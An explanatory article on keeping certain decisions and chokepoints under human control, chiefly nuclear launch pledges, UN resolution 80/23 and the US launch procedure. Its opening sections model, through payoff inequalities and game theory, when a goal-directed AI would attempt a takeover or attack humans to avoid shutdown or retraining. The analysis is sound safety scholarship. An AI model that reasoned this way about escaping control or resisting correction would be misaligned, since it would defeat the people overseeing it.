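# Reserving designated decisions and chokepoints for human authority

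## What it means to reserve a decision for humans

Reserving a decision for humans means settling in advance that a person will make it, however capable AI systems become. Several governments have promised this for the use of nuclear weapons. In May 2026, the United States reaffirmed that it would keep a human "in the loop", in all cases, for informing and executing the President's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) lists this pledge and similar ones, including the 2024 statement by the American and Chinese presidents affirming human control over the decision to use such weapons. Militaries, grid operators and banks also keep people in charge of certain steps in releasing other weapons, distributing electricity and moving money, sometimes by rule and sometimes only by custom.

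A *reserved decision* is one that a rule, a contract or a physical design leaves to a human and denies to an AI system. The means matters because a switch that can only be turned by hand still works after people forget why it is there, while a rule works only as long as people follow it.

A *chokepoint* is a point that an activity must pass through, so whoever controls it can stop the activity. If a single substation feeds a data centre and the site has no generators, the substation is a chokepoint for everything that runs inside.

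Control of a chokepoint does not always give people *leverage*, the ability to change what another party does by granting or withholding something it needs. The operator of that substation has leverage over an AI system that needs the data centre. A government that keeps launch codes from the same system is practising *denial*, which limits the harm the system can do by withholding a capability but does not make the system need the government. People often call both "keeping control", but they have quite different effects on a system that might prefer to be rid of its controllers.

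Three further terms describe the person's role. With a human *in the loop*, the system cannot act until someone approves the particular action; the US Defense Department's 2012 definition for weapons requires a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody approves the system's actions or watches to stop them. The first two differ mainly in the effect of doing nothing, which blocks the action when the human is in the loop and allows it when the human is on the loop. Neither term specifies how much the person must understand, so an officer who approves a strike after reading only an AI-written summary still counts as in the loop.

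### Three aims that people run together

The most common reason for reserving a decision for humans is fear of accidents. According to the Arms Control Association, many experts and governments worry that AI in nuclear operations will raise the risk of miscalculation as humans lose effective control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes some ways a machine could get a launch decision wrong. It might overlook something that people grasp intuitively, inherit biases from its training data and designers, or be manipulated by an adversary. The paper cites the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks an AI programmed to assume rational actors might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

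They also grant that delegation could make such decisions more rational, which complicates the accident argument. That argument is empirical. It depends on whether people or machines err less and whether they make different errors, so it could weaken as the machines improve. It also depends on the person actually exercising judgement. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when one's own judgement or other evidence should override it *automation bias*, and a person who does this delays the decision without making it safer.

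Accountability is a separate aim. In a comment to the United Nations in December 2024, Russia said that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for the decision to use force. This reason would still apply if machines were proven to make fewer mistakes, because nobody can put a program on trial. Accountability requires an identifiable person who had the authority, information and time to decide otherwise. An officer who has eight seconds to confirm a machine's choice of target may formally satisfy the rule but serve mainly to take the blame.

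The remaining aim is to keep AI systems dependent on people, so that a system with goals of its own would lose something by turning against them. Rendall and colleagues count automated launch decisions among the ways an arms race could lead to war, and they treat the loss of human control over AI as a separate danger. The distinction matters because a measure can reduce the risk of war without making AI systems depend on people. If only a president can order a launch, a software fault is less likely to start a war. But no AI system needs a nuclear launch to keep running, so this rule doesn't make AI systems dependent on the president.

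Of these aims, preventing accidents matters most in the nuclear pledges, with accountability close behind. The American launch procedure mainly serves accountability, because it establishes whose order counts. Perimeter, the "dead hand" system, also concerns accidents, but the Soviet state accepted a greater risk of them to make retaliation more certain. Rules on weapons release mostly serve accountability. The dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon over autonomous weapons is mainly about accidents, because much of the disagreement is over whether the models are reliable enough.

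Operators keep people in power dispatch (deciding, minute by minute, how much each generator produces) to avoid blackouts. Banks keep people in payment settlement (the step at which a payment becomes final) to avoid errors and to know who approved a transfer. Those reasons are ordinary, but these are also the two cases where the dependence aim can apply, because an AI system needs electricity to run and money to buy things.

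### The payoff argument

Dependence only protects people if it changes what an AI system would choose to do, and a little algebra shows what that requires. Take an agent with goals of its own. Complying with people is worth C to it, measured by how well its own goals fare. Alternatively it can attempt a takeover, meaning any attempt to put itself beyond human control for good. The attempt succeeds with probability p and is then worth T; it fails with probability 1 − p and is then worth F. An agent that maximises expected value complies when

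C > p·T + (1 − p)·F

or, after rearranging (and assuming that success beats failure), when p is below (C − F) / (T − F).

Suppose C = 60, T = 100 and F = 0. The agent complies when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.7, an attempt has an expected value of 70, which is more than 60, so the agent makes it.

A reservation can change this result by lowering p, the agent's chance of success. If people hold a chokepoint that the agent would have to capture, p might fall from 0.7 to 0.5. With every other value unchanged, an attempt would then be worth only 50, and the agent would comply. Denial works mainly by lowering p, since an agent without weapons is less likely to win.

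Lowering T has a similar effect. If the agent could win but could not run power stations or chip factories without the people it had defeated, success might be worth 80 instead of 100. The threshold would rise to 60/80, or 0.75, and the agent with a 0.7 chance would now comply, because its attempt would be worth 56. Leverage therefore works even against an agent that expects to win, provided that what people supply stops when they are gone.

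A reservation might also lower F, for instance by leaving people able to shut down an agent that has tried and failed. This is the weakest of the three effects because failure counts only in proportion to 1 − p, so lowering F does least to deter the agents most likely to succeed. At the original values, F has to fall below about −33 to deter an agent with a 0.7 chance of success, and below −300 to deter one with a 0.9 chance.

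Restrictions can also lower the other side of the inequality by making compliance less attractive. An agent with p = 0.5 complies at C = 60, but if many required approvals reduce C to 45 without changing p or T, the same agent is better off not complying. That seems a good reason to reserve only a few important decisions and chokepoints.

The argument assumes that the agent knows about the reservation, estimates p well, and prefers complying to failing. If a secret safeguard has cut p from 0.7 to 0.5 and the agent still believes it is 0.7, the agent will make the attempt and succeed half the time. The secret safeguard may limit the damage, but it doesn't deter the attempt. An overconfident agent will also attack at odds that should have stopped it. If failing is no worse for the agent than complying (F = C), the threshold drops to zero and any chance of success is enough for it to attack.

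The inequality describes a single choice, but an agent can also wait. If it expects p to rise from 0.5 to 0.7 next year, it can comply now and attempt a takeover then, so a reservation only postpones the problem unless people maintain it.

### Whether an AI system would want power at all

None of this matters if AI systems have no interest in taking over. The usual reason for thinking they might is *instrumental convergence*, which Bostrom (2012) stated as the thesis that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. The argument is that staying in existence, gathering resources and keeping its goals intact help an agent achieve almost any final goal, whether that is curing diseases or making paperclips.

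In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects to inferring that something is rational to pursue because it is useful to have. He writes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he might fail. In terms of the inequality, a large T does not show that the pursuit is rational unless we also know C, p and F. Some people reply that the costs of gaining power would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so this reply assumes knowledge of the agent's desires, which the argument was supposed to do without.

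He then imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what rationality alone would incline her to do. Between any two acts, her desires are as likely to favour one as the other. When she has several options, he finds biases towards acts that leave less to chance, towards preserving her present desires, and towards acts that keep more choices open later. He finds no general bias towards survival or resources, and concludes that the biases he did find give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. The bias towards preserving desires still matters for reservations, because an agent that expects its owners to retrain it may see little value in complying, which means a low C.

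In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the thesis. He describes an agent's position by the lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) the agent can choose from, and treats a position as more powerful when it offers a wider range of lotteries. If one position extends another's range in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, an expected-value maximiser with almost any goals prefers it. Such an agent will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach that position. This is the payoff inequality again, with 1 − p as the risk.

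Most real choices involve trade-offs, though, and Tarsney proves that in those cases no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. His proof compares two positions. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the others equally likely. In the second, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. Suppose there are ten outcomes. An agent that finds nine of them perfect and one worthless will prefer the first position, which gives it an expected value of 1, compared with about 0.92 in the second. An agent that finds one perfect and nine worthless will prefer the second position, which gives it 0.25, compared with about 0.11 in the first.

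The same difference in temperament would change C. An agent content with nearly any future might value compliance at 95 out of 100, and would then rebel only if its chance of success were above 95 per cent. One that cares about a single unlikely outcome might value compliance at 10 and rebel at any chance above 10 per cent. Nobody can tell from the outside which kind of agent they are dealing with, so the threshold of 0.6 is only an illustration.

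Tarsney does think we can predict that most expected-value maximisers would be tempted by absolute or nearly absolute power, unless their prospects without it were already very good or the downsides of seeking it were very serious. In a world of many powers where nobody can hope for that much, he expects the convergence thesis to be relatively little help in predicting what agents will do. If he is right, the best thing a reservation can do is keep near-absolute power out of reach, and a small reduction in p from an already high value may be worth very little. He leaves open how often an agent would seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure has serious consequences, which is the situation reservations are meant to create. He also notes that an agent might be averse to seeking power in a way that no calculation of outcomes would capture.

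*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds to the sceptical case by arguing that agents have several goals and are not always willing to pursue one at the expense of all the others. To predict catastrophe, one would have to show that AI systems care so little about the consequences that they would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity to gain power. This bears on T, because a successful takeover is worth less to an agent that puts even moderate weight on things the takeover would destroy. The objection seems sound against the claim that power-seeking is inevitable. It is weaker against the case for precaution, since reserving a decision does little harm if the worry turns out to be wrong, as long as it does not lower C.

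### When people are players too

So far C has been a fixed number, but it depends on what people do to an agent that complies. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein treat the matter as a game between two players. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give humans and AIs the same two moves, to attack or to ignore the other side. An attack by humans includes shutting the system down, retraining it or controlling it totally. The payoffs are these, with the AI's first in each pair:

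| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The AI does better by attacking whether humans attack (1,000 rather than 0) or ignore it (5,000 rather than 3,000). Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000, although each would have gotten 3,000 if both had ignored each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein say that only the order of the payoffs matters, and they acknowledge that other games could describe the situation. They chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape, so the result is better read as a bad case to plan for than as a forecast.

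This weakens reservations that rely on punishment. An AI in this game already expects humans to shut it down, so threatening it with shutdown adds no deterrent, because C has fallen to the level of F. A reserved off-switch could make things worse if the AI cannot tell a switch that people keep for emergencies from one they are about to use.

Promising the AI better treatment would raise C, but such promises are fragile. Salib and Goldstein consider a right not to be deleted, under which humans still exploit the AI's labour but leave it 1,500 and keep 3,500. The arrangement holds because the AI prefers 1,500 to the 1,000 it would get from fighting, and humans prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get from leaving the AI alone. If the prize for a one-sided attack falls from 5,000 to 3,999, there is no longer enough to give the AI more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. Even when there is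 enough for both, a strategic AI would know that humans could later take the right away.

Salib and Goldstein's own remedy is to give AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue, so that both sides gain more from peaceful trade than from conquest. In one respect this is the opposite of reserving decisions for people, because it gives AI systems more resources. But it shares the dependence aim's premise that people are safest while they have something an AI system wants. They suggest that even an AI better than people at every task could gain by leaving people some jobs, such as maintaining server farms, and spending its own computing power on more valuable work.

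Conflict also wastes resources. In one of their examples, a war destroys 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Fighting therefore gives each side an expected 40 per cent of the original resources, and either side should prefer any larger share offered peacefully. In the inequality, p is 0.5, T is 80 and F is 0. People facing defeat could lower T further by destroying what the attacker wants, as retreating armies have done by burning their own crops.

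How much difference it makes to reserve a decision for humans depends on how powerful the AI system is. Salib and Goldstein call a system low-power if people can reliably control it whatever its goals, and give the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI could turn off at once. Such a system has almost no chance of winning a conflict with people, so a reservation changes little. A high-power system would almost certainly win, would lose almost nothing by fighting, and may need nothing that people have. Reservations can make a difference for the wide range of systems in between, which might win or lose.

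They argue that this range extends a long way up. An AI could ignore the losses from conflict only if it had cheap weapons that kill people, leave the world's resources untouched and work too fast for anyone to respond. It could ignore the benefits of trade only if it had almost no limits on its time, computing power and energy. They allow an exception that applies directly to electricity. If energy is the input an AI system lacks most, and people need the same energy to live, then keeping people alive leaves less energy for the system, and T goes up when people are gone.

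## The US–China statement on nuclear weapons and the pledges around it

On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru. According to the American account, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

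These words come from read-outs, the summaries that each government publishes after a meeting, not from a joint document. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the same wording from both. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on Biden's National Security Council, also recalls one sentence appearing in both. He says in the ChinaTalk interview *Nukes and AI* that American officials had worked for a couple of years to get it, and that a shared sentence counts as a win in US–China arms control. But he adds, "I wouldn't call it an agreement".

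Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, did call it an agreement. In the White House transcript of his briefing in Lima, he said that the two countries had never made this statement before and that it gave them a foundation for further work on nuclear risk and AI safety. He did not believe anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI, but he worried about the longer-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on anything in either field. A simple principle seemed to him a good place to start. He declined to predict any further steps, and he replied "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether the incoming Trump administration had given any assurance that it would carry out the agreement.

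The wording fits Vaddi's description better than Sullivan's. The presidents affirmed a need but committed to no particular action, so neither government could accuse the other of breaking a specific promise. Still, it was unusual for China to go this far. Chris McGuire, a former American official, says in the same interview that Chinese officials are rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy. A reporter in Lima pointed out that China had declined to sign a broader text in Seoul earlier that year, but Sullivan would not explain what had changed.

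### What the sentence covers

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, networks, people and procedures that states use to detect nuclear attacks and to give and carry out nuclear orders. The leader's decision is one step in this process. Before the leader decides, sensors pick up what might be an attack, analysts judge whether it is real, planners prepare targets and options, and advisers recommend an option. After the decision, officers transmit the order and crews carry it out.

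The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Suppose an AI system identifies a group of radar tracks as incoming missiles, draws up three responses and recommends one. A president with five minutes left to decide approves it. Both governments could say that a human had kept control over that decision, although the president knew nothing about the attack except what the system had reported.

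The sentence also leaves out every other kind of weapon, and some of these affect nuclear risk. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, gives the example of AI that continuously tracks another country's missile launchers and submarines. If that country feared losing its ability to retaliate, it might strike first in a crisis or build more weapons. Human leaders would make both choices, so the pledge would not prevent either.

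The two governments also did not define "control". Their sentence therefore does not rule out a leader switching on a system that retaliates automatically and then arguing that a human had made the decision in advance.

The narrow scope was partly deliberate, at least on the American side. McGuire says people sometimes misstate the principle as "no AI in NC3", which he calls profoundly wrong. He expects AI to be hugely beneficial to early warning and detection, and wants to reserve only the decision to use the weapons for humans. On this view, better information makes a president less likely to launch by mistake, so a pledge that kept AI out of warning systems would make an accident more likely.

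Others doubt that the information would be better. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that there is little data on which to train or test such systems, so a system that performs well in simulations may perform poorly in a real crisis. The output can also look more objective than a person's assessment, which encourages operators under pressure to rely on it too much. Kimball cites a warning by Jack Shanahan, the general who first directed the Pentagon's AI centre, that when AI combines many sources into one picture, leaders may place false confidence in that picture.

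Both arguments could be right, because a system could catch more real attacks and also be harder to question when it is wrong. There have been no nuclear missile attacks, so the only evidence about which effect is larger comes from simulations and the record of false alarms. Neither shows how a president would treat an AI-written warning with minutes to respond.

In March 2026 the commander of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it analyse large streams of data. He was describing the command's work in general, so this does not show that AI has a part in launch orders. But the Lima sentence does not rule out using AI for that kind of analysis.

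### The pledges before and after Lima

The American policy began outside the Pentagon. In January 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, urged the United States and other leading powers to affirm that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. McGuire, then at the White House, proposed a similar statement in mid-2021. He remembers Defense Department officials finding the idea weird and asking why anyone would let AI make such a decision. He says the statement got into the government's next review of nuclear policy almost because officials had bigger issues to fight over.

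Vaddi says that this review, which the Biden administration published in October 2022, made the United States the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to adopt such a policy, and that Britain and France followed later that year. The Arms Control Association's dates do not support this order, at least for published texts, because two came before the review. In June 2022 Britain promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use it made of AI. In August the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint working paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises those three countries, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states.

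In the working paper, the three governments committed themselves to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. "Informing" covers the warnings, assessments and advice that reach the leader before the decision, and "executing" covers the work of the officers who transmit and carry out the order. In the example above, the president's approval of the second option would not be enough, because people would also have to take part in deciding that the radar tracks were missiles and in any other step critical to what the president was told.

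The October review used nearly the same language but promised a human "in the loop" and covered decisions to stop using nuclear weapons as well as to start. Stopping matters because a machine that kept firing after one side wanted to end the war would do as much damage as one that fired first.

Attempts to get other countries to adopt this language had mixed results. In 2023 the US State Department included it in a draft declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but Kimball notes that the published version no longer contains it. The *Blueprint for Action*, the outcome document of a 2024 international summit on military AI in Seoul, does include it. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint, but China declined to sign it. The Lima sentence, which drops both "informing" and "executing", was therefore as much of the principle as Xi would accept.

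China's next statement, a white paper on arms control in November 2025, covered more than nuclear weapons. In it, the government wrote that human beings must "take the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. That aim does not cover a leader who orders a launch because of a false warning, since the leader has authorised it. A person can also bear ultimate responsibility for a decision that a machine has largely shaped.

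Russia has been warier of shared wording. In its December 2024 comment to the United Nations, it called human control over weapons with AI an important constraint, but it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. The objection has some merit, though Russia's own term, "human control", is no better defined.

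Three of the five recognised nuclear powers returned to the subject in their national reports to the 2026 NPT conference. Russia reported that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's highest leaders, and called this approach an "immutable constant". A role can be decisive without being exclusive, so the wording leaves room for automatic steps below the highest leaders. France referred back to the 2022 working paper. The United States repeated its "in the loop" pledge but dropped the phrase "all actions critical to", which had tied human involvement to each critical action. The new wording could mean the same, or that one person somewhere in the process is enough. Congress's own version, in the defence law for the 2025 fiscal year, covers only the execution of the president's decisions.

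India and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons but are outside the treaty, have made statements too. In February 2026 India's foreign secretary told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" would remain under human control. In October an Indian delegate told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that the decision to use nuclear weapons "should be taken by humans", as News India Times (2026) reported. The October wording is narrower, because "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" could include where to deploy them and when to put them on alert. Pakistan has told the United Nations that it supports meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urges every nuclear-weapon state to endorse the principle. The Arms Control Association lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea.

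The table compares the main texts. The last two columns show whether each pledge extends to the steps on either side of the decision.

| Pledge | What humans keep | Informing the leader | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | Political control of nuclear weapons | Not stated | Not stated |
| US, Britain and France, August 2022 | Control of and involvement in critical actions | Yes | Yes |
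| US, October 2022 | A human in the loop for critical actions, to start or stop nuclear use | Yes | Yes |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Control of and involvement in critical actions | Yes | Yes |
| US and China, November 2024 | Control over the decision to use | No | No |
| China, November 2025 | Ultimate responsibility; control of relevant weapons systems | No | Partly, through control of the weapons |
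| India, February 2026 | Control over decisions regarding nuclear weapons | Not stated | Not stated |
| US, May 2026 | A human in the loop for decisions to start or stop nuclear use | Yes | Yes |
| Russia, May 2026 | A decisive role in the nuclear field | Unclear | Unclear |
| Pakistan, comment to the UN | Support for meaningful control over decisions to use | Only through the Blueprint | Only through the Blueprint |

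The American pledges look the most demanding because "in the loop" has an official definition, but the Pentagon wrote that definition for choosing targets. It does not cover what being in the loop means when informing the president, so the pledges are least clear where they go furthest beyond the Lima sentence. An officer who reads out an AI system's assessment might qualify, or might need to have examined the sensor data independently.

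The Arms Control Association describes the pledges as a broad but loose consensus. As of July 2026, it found no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into practice.

### The Shenzhen understanding

On 19 November 2026, about two years after Lima, President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" or SI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying the two leaders agreed to keep people always "involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

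This would go well beyond the Lima statement because it would cover conventional weapons. But Bessent's first formula applies to any military decision, while his second applies only to major actions. He repeated that limit when he said that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. A drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle without human approval would violate the first formula but probably not the second.

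"Involved" is also weaker than "control". Someone who starts an operation and then lets the software choose the targets is involved in it. In Bessent's first formula, the AI makes the decisions and people take some part.

American policy makes the narrow reading more likely. Less than two months earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Those plans would be hard to reconcile with an intention to put a person into every military decision made with AI.

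Neither government has published a text that confirms Bessent's account. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. At a press conference, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but did not repeat Bessent's wording, and the White House did not answer Frudd's request for comment. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that, as of 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

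The Chinese account differs in substance. Rediff (2026), an Indian news site, quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" and to prevent security risks. In the quoted passage, Xi is proposing this, and Xinhua does not report that Trump accepted. The passage concerns AI in general and mentions neither weapons nor military decisions, so it is broader than Bessent's version. It is also vaguer, because it does not identify any decision that people must make.

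The best evidence for the understanding is therefore one American official's description. It is limited but believable, because Xi's reported words and Trump's remark about guardrails are consistent with it. The Lima sentence appeared in the same form in both governments' read-outs, but after Shenzhen China could accept Bessent's formula, reject it or say that the leaders had only exchanged views, without contradicting any Chinese text. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put something in writing.

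A written limit would matter most in wartime, when commanders are short of time. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. He thinks commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. He concedes there are still few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error would start or escalate a war. Without such scenarios, it is difficult to know which decisions to reserve for people.

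After their own meeting, Trump and Xi met Russian President Vladimir Putin, and the three leaders issued a joint declaration. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, on reform of the United Nations, more production of refined petroleum, immunity for state officials from international courts, and nuclear war. The leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. The declaration does not mention AI. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the White House and the Russian and Chinese foreign ministries each published a version, and that the versions differed mainly in the order of the names.

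The promised dialogue could take up AI, but the declaration does not require it to. The leaders set no date, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The declaration shows that the three governments can agree on a text and publish it within hours. They did not do this for human control of AI, even though all three had already affirmed some version of human control for nuclear weapons.

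### Resolution 80/23 and the states that opposed it

The countries without nuclear weapons had meanwhile tried to turn the separate pledges into a common standard. Mexico proposed a resolution in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, as Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* records. On 1 December 2025 the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions.

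In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded that human control and oversight be maintained over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It urged nuclear-weapon states that had not yet done so to publish policies that affirm this principle, put it into operation, and state that the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It asked states to tell relevant forums voluntarily how they were implementing the policies, without prejudice to national security, and called for common understandings and confidence-building measures.

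The resolution is wider than the Lima sentence because it covers the whole system, from the first sensor to the final order. But its standard for most of that system is fairly mild. If an AI program sorted radar data by itself while an officer watched and could overrule it, that would count as human oversight. The text rules out autonomous action only for decisions on nuclear use. A state could accept all of it and still use AI extensively in early warning, as McGuire recommends. The resolution is also not legally binding, despite the word "demands".

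No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution, although seven of the nine have affirmed some form of the principle behind it, before the vote or since. The Assembly even cited the Lima statement and the British and French policy with approval in the preamble. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. The other opponents were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

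According to Mennesson and Harjani, the United States, Britain and France said they could not support a text that did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command systems. The three states described the text accurately, since the Assembly mentioned possible benefits for disarmament, such as better verification, but none for command systems. Their objection is weaker as a reason for voting no, because nothing in the resolution would have stopped them from pursuing those benefits. The commitment in their own 2022 working paper did not mention the benefits either, and it was at least as demanding about the steps critical to nuclear use.

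China gave similar reasons but abstained. The resolution would have been a larger step for China because at Lima it had affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Russia thought it premature for the General Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear-armed states had discussed it among themselves. This is partly reasonable, because only those states know how their systems work. But they were not holding that discussion. The 2026 NPT conference, where the five recognised powers could have advanced it, was the third in a row to end without a consensus document.

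Pakistan's objections dealt more directly with the resolution's content. It argued that the resolution missed risks from AI outside command systems, and that it ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states manage these systems and how much they disclose about them. Kimball's example of AI that tracks submarines and missile launchers shows that the resolution did leave out real risks outside command systems. That would be a reason to extend the resolution, but not obviously a reason to withhold support from what it already contained.

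Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the opponents wanted to avoid creating even non-binding expectations about their conduct. The small gap between the Western pledges and the resolution supports this. For the United States, Britain and France, the resolution would mainly have added an expectation that they explain to others how they put their pledges into practice. A more sympathetic version of the same explanation is that diplomats reuse language from one resolution in the next, so a government that expects a stricter text later has reason to object early.

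The American vote also reflected a broader change of policy. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general in 2025, after supporting it in 2024. The American delegation said that the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. It was not explaining its vote on resolution 80/23, but its reasoning suggests that the administration would have resisted most UN measures on military AI whatever their wording. Britain and France were not among the five opponents of the companion resolution, so they seem to have objected specifically to the Assembly taking up nuclear command.

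In resolution 80/23 the Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026. The disarmament committee debated nuclear weapons in October, and several delegates raised AI in command systems. The News India Times account of the debate mentions no successor resolution, but in 2025 the Assembly did not vote on the committee's proposals until December.

### Proposals from outside government

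People outside government have also made proposals, including the Global Call for AI Red Lines in 2025 and the Rome Declaration in July 2026. The Global Call, signed by Nobel laureates, former heads of state and AI researchers, urged governments to agree on international limits for AI by the end of 2026. Its organisers gave delegating nuclear launch authority to AI as one example of what governments could prohibit. Such a prohibition would have much the same scope as the Lima statement, in which Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Unlike that statement, it would give other states a rule to cite if a government broke it.

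Kimball also wants to widen the scope. In July 2026 he told an assembly of Nobel laureates at Castel Gandolfo, near Rome, that keeping a human in the loop was necessary but could not prevent every kind of accident that AI might cause in nuclear operations. He argued that national policies were inadequate because governments can change them, and he called for new laws and international agreements. Some of his proposals are specific enough to compare with the pledges.

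He would keep AI that helps with early warning physically disconnected from launch authority. A false alarm could still reach the president, but no software fault could carry it from the sensors to the missiles. The Lima sentence, by contrast, relies on officials to follow a policy. He would also add "firebreaks", automatic blocks that prevent any step towards nuclear use or escalation until a person approves it.

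Neither measure would help a president who believed a false warning. Kimball's proposal on targeting would address part of that problem by barring AI from choosing targets for nuclear war plans and from drawing up new target lists during a nuclear war. In the earlier example, the AI system could still report the radar tracks, but people would have to work out the three responses, which might take longer than five minutes. Kimball therefore also wants nuclear-armed states to give up plans for prompt retaliation, which would give people more time to check the warning before acting on it.

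Kimball and McGuire disagree most on this point. McGuire would reserve the president's decision for humans and welcome AI elsewhere, while Kimball would also reserve some of the planning and slow the process down to give people time to exercise judgement. Kimball's approach offers more protection against automation bias, but governments would find it much harder to adopt, because a state that fears losing its missiles in a first strike may see delay as a danger in itself.

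To check on progress, Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states regularly tell a standing group of government experts how they use AI in command systems and what they have done to reduce the risks. He took the idea from resolution 80/23, in which the Assembly asked only for voluntary reports. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution.

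## How the American nuclear launch procedure keeps a human decision in it

In the United States, only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons. Officials call this *sole authority*, and the National Security Council first wrote it down in 1948. The President does not need the agreement of Congress or the military, and neither can overrule the order. The launch procedure is meant to transmit the President's order quickly and to prevent a launch without one.

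### From the satellites to the launch keys

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reconstructs the procedure from public documents and interviews with former officials. The procedure starts years before any crisis, when military planners turn the President's written guidance into strike options, which lawyers check against the law of armed conflict.

If Russia launched missiles, satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once, and ground stations would pass the data to the Pentagon and two other command centres. All of this happens automatically. Duty teams at two of the centres would then judge how confident they were that the attack was real, using any other intelligence they had. Radars would give them separate evidence, but radars can't identify long-range missiles until about ten minutes after launch.

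If the teams were confident enough, officers would set up a conference call and bring in progressively more senior people. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably add the President immediately, so the President might have to decide before the radars had confirmed anything.

If the President wanted to discuss nuclear options, the call would become a formal decision conference. The commander of Strategic Command would probably explain the options, which are in a "black book" that a military aide carries in a briefcase near the President. A former aide compared the simplified list to a "Denny's breakfast menu". The President could choose from it, ask for a new plan or wait. Planners can design a small strike fairly quickly but would not have time to design one with hundreds of weapons.

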